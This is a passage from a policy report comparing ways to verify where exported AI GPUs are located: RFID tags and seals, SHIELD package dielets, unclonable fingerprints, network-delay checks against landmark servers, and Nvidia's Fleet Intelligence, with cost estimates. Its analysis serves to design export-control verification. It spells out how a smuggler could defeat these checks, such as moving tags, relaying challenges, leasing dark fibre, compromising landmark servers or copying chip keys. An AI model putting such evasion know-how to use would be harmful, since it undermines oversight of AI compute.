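Roger Johnston and Jon Warner, who tested tags and seals at the Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories, have long criticised the use of RFID for security. They argue that it is an inventory technology, meant to cope with mistakes such as a pallet on the wrong shelf rather than with people who want the count to be wrong. They say such people could move an ordinary RFID tag to another object, counterfeit it or deceive its reader.

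Newer tags address some of this criticism. A tag with a secret key is much harder to counterfeit than one that returns a fixed number, and distance bounding makes relay attacks harder. Some manufacturers also sell labels with a thin conductive loop that breaks when somebody peels the label off. The tag reports the broken loop at the next reading.

The loop protects well against a shop thief, who has a few seconds and one attempt, but a data centre's owner has years, can buy spare tags to practise on, and has much more to gain. At $30,000 per GPU, moving the tag from one eight-GPU server frees $240,000 worth of chips. Johnston and Warner's objection about removal therefore still applies to most tags on the outside of servers.

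Nuclear inspectors distinguish tags, which identify objects, from seals, which show whether somebody has opened a container. A verifier could use both by tagging each server and sealing its lid, so that the owner could not replace the GPUs without breaking the seal.

Repairs complicate this because opening a server breaks its seal. If staff had to open one server in ten each year, the example site with 1,250 servers would have 125 broken seals, or about one every three days. Each time, a representative of the verifier would have to check the server and attach a new seal. The verifier would also need to know which GPU went where. According to Avellar and Grunewald, American export rules do not generally require companies to keep inventory logs, although approved data centres in one special programme must keep them and report twice a year.

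### Crates, servers, boards and packages

The closer a tag is to the GPU's silicon, the harder it is to separate the two.

| Tag attached to | How the owner could separate it from the GPU | What a valid reading covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping crate | Unpack the crate | The crate |
| Server chassis | Detach the tag, or open the case and take the GPUs | The server's case |
| Circuit board | Desolder the tag, or desolder the GPU and put it on another board | The board, and probably the GPU |
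| Chip package | Cut the tag out of the package, at some risk to both | The package, and the GPU inside unless somebody has rebuilt it |

A crate tag is useful only while the goods stay in the crate. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Company-1, where somebody repacked them. Crate tags could have confirmed the delivery to Company-1 and then been left in the empty boxes.

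A chassis tag survives repacking, but the chassis is worth very little compared with the GPUs inside it. If moving a tag took ten minutes, one person could move the tags on a thousand servers in about 167 hours, and those servers would hold $240 million worth of GPUs.

Separating a GPU from a tag on its circuit board takes more skill. Repair shops already melt the solder to remove GPU packages from faulty boards, then mount them on new ones. If a shop charged $500 for this, that would be less than 2% of the price of a $30,000 GPU. A board tag would deter someone who wanted to resell complete modules quickly, but probably not a covert adversary with its own workshop.

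The package is the protective structure around the silicon, and in the leading AI GPUs it also contains the memory. It is the best place to bind a tag to the chip, but a tag there is the hardest to read by radio. An inspector can read a tag on a crate or chassis from several metres away. A tag on the board is inside the metal case, where ODIN could not read its memory-module tags, and a tag on the package is also close to a large metal heat sink.

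### Trackers hidden in shipments

US officials have already secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they considered at high risk of diversion, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in a Reuters report carried by The Nation, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside servers from Dell and Super Micro, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). The servers contained chips from Nvidia and AMD.

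Unlike an NFC or passive RFID tag, a typical shipment tracker has a battery, finds its own position from satellites or mobile phone masts, and sends it over a mobile network. It can therefore report from a place that investigators did not know about, without needing a reader there.

Secrecy protects the tracker from removal. It only has to stay hidden for a few weeks, so it does not need to withstand years of attack by an owner who knows where it is. A tracker in the packaging can be lost when smugglers change the boxes, which is presumably one reason to hide some inside the servers.

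American investigators have used such trackers for decades, according to Fortune (2025), and they use them on AI chips to build cases against smugglers. They track only selected shipments this way. If the law required a tracker in every server, every smuggler would know to look for one. The trackers would then have to be firmly attached too, and their batteries would need replacing from time to time.

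### SHIELD, a tag inside the chip package

The American defence research agency DARPA has developed a tag for the chip package itself. It started the programme, Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD), because of counterfeit parts in military equipment. In the two years before DARPA (2014) announced the programme, investigators had linked more than one million suspect parts to known supply-chain problems. Counterfeiters often take old chips from scrap, change the markings and sell them as new.

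DARPA wanted a "dielet", a piece of silicon 100 micrometres square, that a manufacturer could insert in another chip's package. It would draw power from a probe held close to it, prove its identity cryptographically and record attempts to tamper with it. It also had to be too fragile to remove in one piece. DARPA aimed to make counterfeiting too complex and slow to be profitable.

The research institute SRI International built a working version. Bernstein, Kane and Lantman (2018), in *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*, describe a dielet 30 micrometres thick, which SRI placed in a small well in the package of a programmable chip. An inspector authenticates it as follows:

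1. The inspector holds a reader, connected to a phone or tablet, close to the package. The reader powers the dielet by radio.
2. The dielet identifies itself, and a remote server sends a challenge.
3. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its own 256-bit AES key.
4. The server compares the answer with its record and reports a pass or a failure.

The check takes one to two seconds, including internet delay. Ordinary RFID chips need a separate antenna. In *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, Kane, Braun and colleagues instead put two antennas on the dielet itself so that it would fit in the package. Such small antennas limit the reading distance.

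SRI programmed each secret key during production and stored a copy on the server, which makes the server a valuable target.

### Making the dielet break

Draper, an American engineering laboratory, worked on SHIELD's defences against removal. Freifeld and Chaparala's *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies* describes a test wafer 10 micrometres thick, with patterns etched 7 micrometres deep into its back, leaving 3 micrometres of silicon in places. Bending or pulling a dielet made this way should crack it or change its circuits enough to stop them working.

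The dielet also has to survive installation and normal use, so the pattern must make it weak enough to break when someone tries to remove it, but not so weak that it breaks sooner. Freifeld and Chaparala made and tested many versions, some of which were stronger than plain silicon. They give no figure for how often a dielet broke when somebody tried to remove it.

That figure would matter a great deal to a chip verifier. If each attempt to move a tag had a 10% chance of destroying it, all eight tags from one server would survive only about 43% of the time. If the owner put the broken tags back with the others, a random sample of 60 GPUs would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one broken tag. If only 1% broke, that chance would fall to about 45%. The owner could also blame broken tags on wear, so the verifier would have to know how often tags fail on their own.

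Draper's other defence was an unpowered sensor holding an electric charge that drains away when the dielet gets very hot or receives X-rays. The loss shows up the next time the dielet is read. In tests, the sensor responded to each soldering cycle, which included about 90 seconds above 200 °C. An X-ray dose of about 700 rads had a similar effect, which is far less than the 20,000 or so typically used for detailed X-ray imaging.

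This sensor could help with AI chips because an owner has to heat a GPU to desolder it from its board. A verifier who knew how many times the factory had soldered the package could look for extra heating. Legitimate repairs would leave the same trace, so the verifier would have to compare the reading with repair records.

### What became of SHIELD, and how it would suit a GPU

Serge Leef, a DARPA programme manager, says in AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics* that each dielet costs less than one cent, compared with 25 cents or more for existing security devices. He adds that SHIELD had reached technology readiness level 6, meaning a prototype had worked in realistic conditions but was not yet a product. DARPA was then looking for partners. One large defence contractor was considering SHIELD for tracking parts, and DARPA was helping some semiconductor companies license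 it. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

SHIELD addresses the problem of dummy servers well because it was meant to distinguish genuine components from imitations. Its price is no obstacle for a $30,000 GPU. The difficulties are in packaging and reading the dielets. In one of the supply models Bernstein and colleagues propose, the chipmaker sends finished parts to a separate facility, which installs the dielets. For AI chips, this would add another stop where parts could go missing or a dishonest employee could register the wrong dielet.

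Reading is slow because the inspector has to get the reader almost to the package. If the inspector had to remove and refit eight heat sinks per server, and this took an hour, a sample of 60 servers would take 60 hours instead of the ten hours estimated earlier for opening the cases. Liquid cooling would probably make it even slower. A dielet near the edge of the package might be easier to reach, but nobody appears to have tested one on a modern AI GPU.

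SHIELD also has no distance bounding, so a dummy could in theory contain a relay to a real GPU in China. This would be hard to do on a large scale because the owner would not know which servers the inspector would choose, and would need a reader next to every diverted GPU.

Bernstein and colleagues also mention building the dielet's circuit into the host chip. The radio tag would then be an on-chip component, and the owner would have no separate tag to remove. DARPA moved in a similar direction with its next programme, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon, which aimed to put security functions directly into chip designs.

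### Physically unclonable features

Secret keys prevent copying as long as nobody extracts them. Another defence uses the tiny random differences that manufacturing leaves between objects of the same design. In electronics, a circuit that turns these differences into an identifier is called a physically unclonable function (PUF). For example, many memory cells tend to settle at the same value, 0 or 1, each time they power on. That value depends on variations in each cell the factory cannot control.

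The maker records the pattern at the factory, and the verifier later compares it with a new reading. The two readings never match perfectly, so the verifier must decide how many differences to accept. Suppose a pattern has 256 independent bits, and 10% of them change between readings of the same tag. A genuine tag will differ from its record in about 26 bits, and another tag will differ in about 128. If the verifier accepts up to 64 differences, it will reject a genuine tag about once in 670 billion readings. It will accept a randomly chosen wrong tag even less often.

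These figures cover chance but not deliberate attacks. Tests have shown several weaknesses:

- **Heat and age change the pattern.** The tag needs circuits to correct the errors, which use power and space. GPUs get hot, so this could be a serious problem for a tag in the package.
- **Some PUFs are predictable.** Certain designs give a different answer to each challenge. Researchers who recorded enough answers have trained computer models to predict the rest.
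- **Physical copying is sometimes possible.** With laboratory equipment, researchers have read the pattern of a memory circuit and altered another chip to produce the same one.
- **A fixed pattern is easy to replay.** The tag should therefore not transmit the pattern but use it to create a secret key that never leaves the silicon.

Leef describes a SHIELD dielet with a PUF, whereas the SRI version stored a programmed key. Both identify the dielet. If someone moves the dielet to another package without breaking it, the PUF moves with it.

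A random feature can protect against removal if it covers the joint between two objects. American laboratories developed arms control tags made of reflective particles in clear plastic, applied directly to a missile or other item. When lit from several angles, the particles produce a pattern that is very hard to reproduce, and peeling off the plastic disturbs that pattern. A manufacturer could apply a similar coating over the edge of a radio tag and the GPU package around it, then photograph the result. An inspector would compare a new photograph with the original.

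The IAEA uses the same principle in some of its seals. Staff record the random marks inside its metal seals before use and check them again after an inspector brings the seal back. Closing one type of fibre-optic seal cuts some of its fibres at random, and the inspector photographs the pattern of light from the rest.

Inspectors can check such features only by visiting the site, so they do not help a verifier who wants a reading every hour. On a GPU, the coating would have to be outside the area that touches the heat sink and survive years of heating and cooling. But the verifier needs no secret key, so the owner gains nothing by breaking into a database of keys.

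### When the tag and the chip sign the same challenge

Cryptographic binding uses messages from both devices to show that a particular tag and a particular GPU belong together. A simple version would work like this:

1. At the factory, the GPU and the tag each generate a private key. The maker signs a certificate that lists the two matching public keys as a pair.
2. The verifier sends the same nonce to the GPU over the network and to the tag through the reader.
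3. The GPU signs the nonce together with the tag's identity, and the tag signs it together with the GPU's identity.
4. The verifier checks both signatures against the certificate.

Requiring both the tag and the GPU to sign a nonce defeats a dummy server, which has no GPU key. But it does not prove that the two devices are close together. A tag in Johor and a GPU in Shenzhen could both receive the nonce, sign it and pass.

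To close this gap, the GPU would have to query the tag directly, over a wire or a short radio link, and time the replies. This would work like distance bounding but need less precision, since an extra microsecond in the round trip would allow the tag to be at most about 100 m further away along a cable. The GPU would then sign the measured time and send it to the verifier.

Both versions depend on a secret key inside the GPU. If the owner extracted that key, an ordinary computer in Johor could imitate the GPU and report that the tag was beside it. If the key is secure, the verifier can already authenticate the GPU and roughly locate it without a tag, so a tag would only narrow the location to a building or rack.

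Joint signing also requires the GPU to be running, so it can't be done in a warehouse or on a ship, where a passive tag has its main advantage over on-chip methods. The verifier could instead have the pair sign together just before the server leaves the factory and again when it starts at its destination. In between, port officials could read the tag through the box. The tag would then have to stay securely attached only for the journey, perhaps a few weeks, instead of the GPU's whole working life. If the GPU never started again, the verifier would not know whether it was in storage or somewhere else, and would have to ask the owner to unpack it and switch it on.

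## Verification by components on the chip itself

A GPU that holds its own secret key can answer timed challenges from a distant verifier over the internet, so nobody has to install a tag or a reader beside it. Companies already use timed messages, or pings, to check that data stay in the right country, according to Semiconductor Engineering. IAPS warns that most published schemes come from this work on data location. They are designed for a cloud provider that wants to save money, which is a much weaker opponent than a smuggler.

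### From a secret key to a distance

A check of one GPU could work like this:

1. At the factory, the maker gives the GPU a unique secret key inside a security module and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. A landmark server, which stands at a place the verifier knows, sends the GPU a nonce and starts a clock.
3. The nonce crosses the internet and the owner's network to the server that houses the GPU. The GPU signs it, and the answer returns by a similar route.
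4. The landmark server stops the clock when the answer arrives. It then checks the signature and the certificate.
5. The verifier converts the delay into a maximum distance and compares the result with the GPU's entry in the chip registry.

Only the landmark server needs an accurate clock, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the time on the GPU. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the message has to go both ways. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the maximum distance D in kilometres is

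D = 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid answer after 3 milliseconds. The GPU is at most 300 km away, roughly the distance from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur. It could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Johor or Sumatra. It cannot be in mainland China, since even Hainan, an island off the south coast, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore.

The 3 milliseconds include the time the GPU took to sign. The verifier should not subtract that time unless it knows that the owner cannot make the GPU sign faster. It is safer to repeat the measurement and use the shortest time, because congestion can only add delay. If nine answers take 12 milliseconds and one takes 5, the verifier can rely on the 5. Measurements from other landmark servers narrow the area further, because the GPU must be within the distance limit for each of them.

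A slow answer proves much less about a chip's location than a quick one. IAPS illustrates this with real network delays to a landmark server in Osaka. The average one-way delay from a data centre in Tokyo was 4.665 milliseconds, which places the chip within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. From Shanghai, the delay was 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, although Shanghai is only about 1,400 km from Osaka. With a limit that large, the chip could be in either Japan or China. The verifier would know that the owner's claim was unconfirmed, but could not conclude that somebody had smuggled the chip.

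### What firmware can do, and what needs new hardware

Existing AI chips from Nvidia and AMD have security modules that could probably sign the challenges after a firmware update, according to IAPS. Nvidia's H100 also has a trusted execution environment, a protected area for running sensitive code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this environment as a possible basis for location attestation. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the delay check has worked on H100 chips.

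A firmware update can reach chips that customers have already bought, if the owners install it, but it can't add the antenna that an NFC or RFID tag needs.

| Function | Existing GPU with new firmware or software | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Prove which GPU is answering | Probably enough | None |
| Answer timed challenges over the internet | Probably enough | None on the chip, but the verifier needs landmark servers |
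| Calculate its own position from satellites | Not enough | A receiver, and an antenna that gets a usable signal |
| Detect wifi routers or beacons nearby | Not enough | At least an antenna |
| Measure its distance from a radio in the building | Not enough | A radio with precise timing |
| Stop working without a recent location check | Possible in a weak form | For a strong form, a tamper-resistant timer and a circuit that can halt the chip |

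*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes one of the more ambitious hardware designs, with a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU. A licensed mobile operator or another neutral company runs a private 5G cell at each approved site, and the verifier times the GPU's answers through that cell. Because the radio link ends inside the package, the owner cannot interfere through the server's operating system or its management software.

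Their main concern is variation in how long honest answers take. The verifier has to set its time limit above nearly all of these times, and an attacker can use the gap between the fastest honest answer and that limit to hide a relay. Each millisecond of gap can hide a relay over about 100 km of fibre. On ordinary 5G, the gap in their simulation was 39.28 milliseconds, enough for about 3,900 km. A low-latency 5G setting reduced it to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 km, and the verifier then rejected every attempt to relay from 300 km away.

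These results come from a simulation of one device on an otherwise empty cell. Rajaraman and colleagues expect a real cell to serve hundreds or thousands of GPUs, but they have not simulated this. No chip with such a radio exists yet. The design also needs trusted equipment at every site, which was IAPS's objection to tags. At the example site with 10,000 GPUs, one cell might replace the 79 tag readers, but someone would still have to install it, and a GPU at a site without a cell could not confirm its location. A component on the chip therefore avoids site equipment only if the other end of the measurement can be off-site.

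### Chips that stop without a location check

Unlike a tag, an on-chip component can stop the GPU from working. IAPS suggests that a chip could shut down or slow down when the verifier cannot confirm its location. This would matter most when a shell company vanishes after one delivery, because the company has little reason to care about a failed check, but its Chinese customer needs a GPU that runs.

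An earlier proposal, PowerCATS, would permanently disable a chip that failed a check by erasing its key. Rajaraman and colleagues replace this with a lease, a signed permission to run for a limited time. The GPU gets a new lease each time it passes a check. If the lease expires, the GPU stops until it passes another check. The verifier also investigates any GPU that fails nine or more of its last 1,000 checks.

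How much trouble this causes honest owners depends on the length of the lease. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs, each is checked every hour, and one honest check in 1,000 fails. If a lease lasts one hour, about ten GPUs stop every hour, and a single stopped GPU can interrupt a training run that uses thousands. If a lease lasts three hours, a GPU stops only after three failures in a row. If failures are independent, that would happen about once in eleven years across the whole site. But a broken internet connection would make every GPU fail its checks at the same time, so the site would also need a backup connection or a longer lease.

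### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The system closest to wide use, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, needs no new hardware. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as an optional service for monitoring GPUs. Customers install a small open-source program on their servers, and it reports the GPUs' power use, errors and configuration. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia stressed that the service had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia also said the service could not change how a GPU behaved, which means it could not enforce a lease.

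According to a technical post Nvidia published in May 2026, the Fleet Intelligence agent passes signed evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with reference values to confirm that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. Fleet Intelligence offers this attestation for Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, it can only report what the agent observes.

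On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export-control compliance programmes. It will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The stated purpose is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits," according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

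Several things about the requirement remain unclear:

- **When it starts and how it establishes location.** TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given neither a date nor the precise method for checking location in an audit. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing a method that measures delays to its own servers and will first appear on Blackwell chips.
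- **What happens to a company that refuses.** Nvidia has not disclosed its enforcement procedures or any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.
- **Who has to comply.** CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the requirement as covering "some" overseas providers, while other outlets mention no exceptions for non-US neoclouds.

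Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which would fill ten sites like the one in the example. It does not say how many GPUs it has sold or how many are in use, so nobody can calculate what share of them the service covers. The figure also combines GPUs with and without attestation, and Nvidia does not say how many are outside the United States.

An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would adopt the agent if that helped customers get export approval. A smuggler has no such incentive, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that whoever operates the server can disable or remove the agent. Removal is suspicious only if Nvidia knows which GPUs should be reporting, and a shell company that forwards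 its chips to China would never install the agent. Fleet Intelligence therefore needs the same kind of registry, and the same rule for missing reports, as a system of tag readers.

In this system, Nvidia makes the GPU, vouches for its key, publishes the reference values and runs the service that checks the evidence. This keeps the chip's owner out of the verification, but BIS would depend on a company that earns money from the exports it helps check.

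### Slow routes and coarse positions

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A round trip of 356 milliseconds shows only that the two endpoints are within 35,600 km of each other. No two places on Earth are that far apart, so the measurement can't rule out any location.

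The remedy is to put landmark servers close to the lawful sites, with direct connections to the data centres. In research cited by IAPS, the best methods had a median error below 10 km when landmark servers were numerous and well placed, though most of this research ignored deliberate cheating. Some errors were larger, but even an error of several hundred kilometres would not make a GPU in Singapore or Johor look as if it could be in China.

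### Manipulated delays

An owner can make a GPU seem further away by delaying its answers. In a 2010 study that IAPS describes, Gill and colleagues shifted a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of avoiding detection. The system they tested estimates a most likely position from all the measured delays. A fixed time limit is much harder to defeat. If the verifier accepts a GPU in Singapore only when it answers within 3 milliseconds, delaying the answer makes the check fail.

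Making answers arrive sooner is more useful to a smuggler. IAPS is concerned about dark fibre, which is unused cable that a customer can lease to avoid the detours and congestion of the public internet. Dark fibre could fool a verifier that assumes every connection is as slow as the internet usually is. The 200 km rule still holds, because light travels at the same speed in dark fibre as in other ordinary fibre.

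The verifier can still lose part of this protection by setting the time limit too high. Suppose GPUs that really are in Gdansk often need 2 milliseconds to answer a landmark server in the same city. A limit of 2 milliseconds allows a distance of 200 km, so a GPU in Kaliningrad, about 100 km away, could also pass if it had a good connection. IAPS estimates that one strand of dark fibre between the two cities would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. At $30,000 per GPU, the lower figure is about a quarter of the price of one chip.

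To exclude Kaliningrad, the verifier would need answers within 1 millisecond, which leaves very little time for signing. The GPU could instead calculate secret answer bits in advance and return them immediately, as in distance bounding, but this would require more than the simple challenge and signature that current GPUs support.

Radio and laser links can be faster than fibre, but a message would still take at least 17 milliseconds to travel the roughly 5,200 km from Johor to Shenzhen and back. Under the 200 km rule, the GPU would appear to be up to 1,730 km away, far outside the 300 km limit in the Singapore example. Faster links are therefore mainly a problem near borders, where the verifier has no such margin.

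### Compromised landmark servers

An attacker who controls a landmark server can make it report false delays. Jiang and colleagues (2021), whom IAPS cites, manipulated a third of the servers and shifted a device's estimated position by about 700 km. If the check uses a fixed time limit, a single false report of a quick answer could clear a diverted GPU.

The verifier can require two or three landmark servers to confirm each location. It can also have the servers time one another. Because their positions are known, the verifier can catch a server that reports an impossibly quick response from another. These precautions fail if the attacker controls most of the servers in a region, but the verifier decides where to put them. For export control, the servers need to be near lawful sites, and none has to be in China.

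The owner has physical access to a tag reader in their own building, but would have to break into someone else's guarded facility to reach a landmark server.

### Keys in the owner's hands

The GPU and its secret key are still in the owner's building. If the owner copied the key to an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer could pass every check while the GPU ran in Shenzhen.

Nvidia's confidential-computing features are not designed to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access, according to company documentation cited in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026). Such attacks require expensive laboratory equipment and specialist knowledge. IAPS also treats the secrecy of the key as an assumption that needs further research.

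Giving every GPU a different key is a good defence only while extracting keys remains slow and expensive, because the owner must repeat the extraction for each GPU. At an assumed $30,000 per key, extracting a key would cost as much as the GPU. If a laboratory got the cost down to $1,000, it could copy the keys of 10,000 GPUs for $10 million and hide chips worth $300 million.

Tag readers are more vulnerable to key copying. In the earlier design with one reader for four racks, the owner could hide 128 GPUs by copying a single reader key. With on-chip verification, the owner would have to copy a separate key for each GPU, or 128 in all. IAPS's demand for more secure attestation therefore applies to both approaches.

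Inspections provide a further check. An owner who has replaced 10,000 GPUs with a rack of ordinary computers can pass a landmark server's test, but an inspector would see that the GPUs were missing. To fool the inspector, the owner would need thousands of convincing dummies, and the inspector might still detect the deception by comparing the hall's electricity use with the number of registered GPUs.

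### GPU fingerprinting

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Their method resembles the physically unclonable functions considered for tags, but it runs as ordinary software on an unmodified GPU.

Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to update a shared counter. In each round, one thread on each unit adds 1 to the counter and records the number it found there. The recorded numbers show the order in which the units reached the counter, which differs slightly from one GPU to another. The program repeats this many times and combines the results into a fingerprint. The verifier also sends a number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and adds small delays. A new seed produces a different fingerprint, so the owner cannot replay an old one.

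They tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud service. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, making 480 runs. Eight of every ten runs served as references, and the other two were tests. For each test run, they looked for the reference with the smallest total difference:

| Method | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| One test run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
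| The better match from two test runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, the fingerprints from different seeds were also clearly distinct.

These are promising results for a first test, but the task was easier than the one a verifier would face. The program chose the closest match among 24 GPUs that were all in the reference set. A verifier would need a cutoff for how close a match must be, so that it could reject an unregistered GPU that resembled a registered one, and it might have to do this among millions of chips. Tee and Happel say they still need to test whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts and changes in temperature.

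Each seed should be used only once, so the maker would have to prepare many of them before selling the GPU. A run takes about 2.9 seconds, so the eight reference runs for each seed take about 23 seconds. One check a day for five years would require 1,825 seeds and nearly 12 hours of preparation per GPU. Hourly checks would require almost 12 days.

The length of each run is an even bigger problem for measuring distance. A 1% variation in running time would be 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a distance of 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Johor to Shenzhen. An owner who could run the program 1% faster would gain the same margin. Timing a separate signature would not solve this, because a decoy in Johor with a stolen key could answer the timed challenge itself and forward the fingerprint request to the GPU in Shenzhen.

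A fingerprint can help show that a particular GPU still exists and that somebody can reach it, but it cannot show where the GPU is until the program is much faster or its running time much more regular. The fingerprint would also have to withstand attempts to imitate the GPU in software, and Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether it does. They suggest developing several fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who learns to imitate one cannot be sure of passing the next check.

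### Five situations compared

The table assumes cryptographic tags on the outside of servers, with fixed readers that an inspector has sealed into the building. It also assumes that each GPU has a well-protected key and that landmark servers cover the region.

| Situation | Tags | On-chip verification | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crated chips in a warehouse | An inspector can read tags through the boxes, but cannot tell whether the GPUs are inside | The GPUs have no power and cannot answer | Tags |
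| A powered-off spare | A reader can detect a tagged spare on a shelf | Staff must install the GPU and switch it on | Tags, by a small margin |
| A site without internet | A visitor can scan the servers, or fixed readers can store results for later | Landmark servers cannot reach the GPUs, but a visitor can challenge them over the local network | On-chip verification for identity, tags for speed |
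| A site near a border | A sealed reader places the tag in a particular room | The GPU must answer a nearby landmark server extremely quickly | Tags, if the reader's seal is sound |
| A move between halls in one country | Readers in each hall can detect the change | The delay may not change enough to notice | Tags |

Tags do better in most of these cases, but the cases mainly cover situations where delay measurement is weak. When a GPU is running, connected to the internet and far from any forbidden country, on-chip verification gives stronger evidence of its identity than a tag does and needs no equipment in the building. Most AI chips in lawful use probably meet these conditions.

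Chips in warehouses are the most important exception because smugglers typically divert chips before anyone installs them. BIS could require a new GPU to respond to a landmark server within, say, 60 days of shipment. This would expose chips that never reached a lawful site, although up to 60 days late. If an honest owner's building was behind schedule, an inspector could scan the tags on the boxes, start a few of the servers as a sample, and recommend an extension.

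Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would need about 45 spares a year, few enough that staff could install and start each one once a month without much trouble. The verifier could also use the rate to spot false claims that silent GPUs are spares, since 500 spares would last such a site about eleven years.

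A site may have no internet connection for security reasons, and its owner might then object to radio readers as well. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, considers periodic audits the natural option for such sites. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check serial numbers first and then request cryptographic attestation from a running chip. With access to the local network, an inspector could challenge thousands of GPUs in minutes. The inspector would know where the building was, and responses within 1 millisecond would show that the GPUs were within 100 km of it. Tags would be quicker for finding a particular server on the floor.

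Near a border, tags have an advantage mainly because an inspector has sealed the reader in place. An inspector could instead install and seal a small landmark server in the building. Connected directly to the local network, the server could time the GPUs' answers without any tags. It would be as exposed to tampering by the owner as a tag reader is, but the GPUs would still prove their identity with their own keys.

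Moving a GPU between two halls 500 m apart changes the round-trip time by about 5 microseconds, which normal network variation would hide. A fixed reader would detect the move of a tagged server immediately. However, BIS would have little reason to care unless the export licence named a particular hall or different companies used the two halls. The information could be more valuable to the owner for stock-keeping.

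### Costs and ratings

Avellar and Grunewald attribute their cost estimate for delay-based verification to IAPS, but it is much higher than IAPS's own. IAPS roughly estimates that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty servers would therefore cost about $400,000 to $1.1 million over three years, excluding software. Avellar and Grunewald's lowest figure, $2.5 million a year, would cover the running costs of about 385 servers at $6,500 a year each, many more than the several dozen that IAPS considers enough.

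A tag system costs more as the number of sites grows. Suppose BIS wants to cover 100 sites with 10,000 GPUs each for five years. The table uses the earlier assumptions of $1,500 per UHF reader, $15,000 per site for inspectors to install and seal the readers, and $12,000 a year per site for repeat visits. It adds $5 for the tag on each server.

| System | Initial cost | Yearly cost | Total over five years |
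|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tags on servers, with sealed readers and visits | $14 million | $1.2 million | $20 million |
| Delay-based, Avellar and Grunewald's figures | Up to $1 million | $2.5–12.5 million | Up to $13.5–63.5 million |
| Delay-based, IAPS's prices for 50 servers, without software | $0.1–0.2 million | $0.1–0.3 million | $0.6–1.8 million |

Tags could be the cheaper system on Avellar and Grunewald's figures, even with inspections included, but on IAPS's prices they would cost at least ten times as much. The comparison also depends on the size of the sites. If the same million GPUs were spread over 1,000 sites, inspectors would have to visit ten times as many buildings, while the landmark servers might need few changes. Even the highest total in the table, $63.5 million over five years, is only about $64 per GPU, so cost alone is not enough to choose between the systems.

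Avellar and Grunewald rate delay measurement as highly effective, along with on-site inspections and random requests to return a chip. It is the only highly rated method they class as "not invasive", because nobody has to enter the building or remove a chip. They also class it as novel, meaning that governments do not yet use it to verify export controls. The ratings are the two researchers' judgments, not measured detection rates. The paper was first published by IAPS, the institute that proposed the method for AI chips.

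Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar conclusion. They compared the costs and benefits of pings and physical inspections, which they consider the two best ways to locate AI chips. They found pings more cost-effective and recommended combining them with a small number of inspections. Their summary includes no verdict on NFC or RFID tags, so this finding does not show how tags would compare with either method.

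## What a universal tag standard would have to contain

IAPS considers tags useful only if there is already an agreement to use them universally, but it does not define "universally". The word could refer to the chips, the sites, the technology or the organisations that check the evidence.

| What "universal" could mean | Could tags work without it? |
|---|---|
| Every chip carries a tag | Only if the verifier knows which chips should have one |
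| Every site has readers | Yes, if inspectors bring their own, but only for occasional checks |
| All tags and readers use one protocol | Yes, at extra cost |
| All verifiers share one system of keys and records | In part: they can use separate keys, but they need a common record of where each tag belongs |

### Tags as a counting rule

The argument for tagging every chip comes from arms control. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, Fetter and Garwin (1989) asked how inspectors could verify a treaty that limits the number of missiles or tanks. A complete ban is easier to verify because a single sighting proves a violation. With a limit, inspectors might count 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. They could not tell whether the country had 120 missiles or had fewer and moved some between visits.

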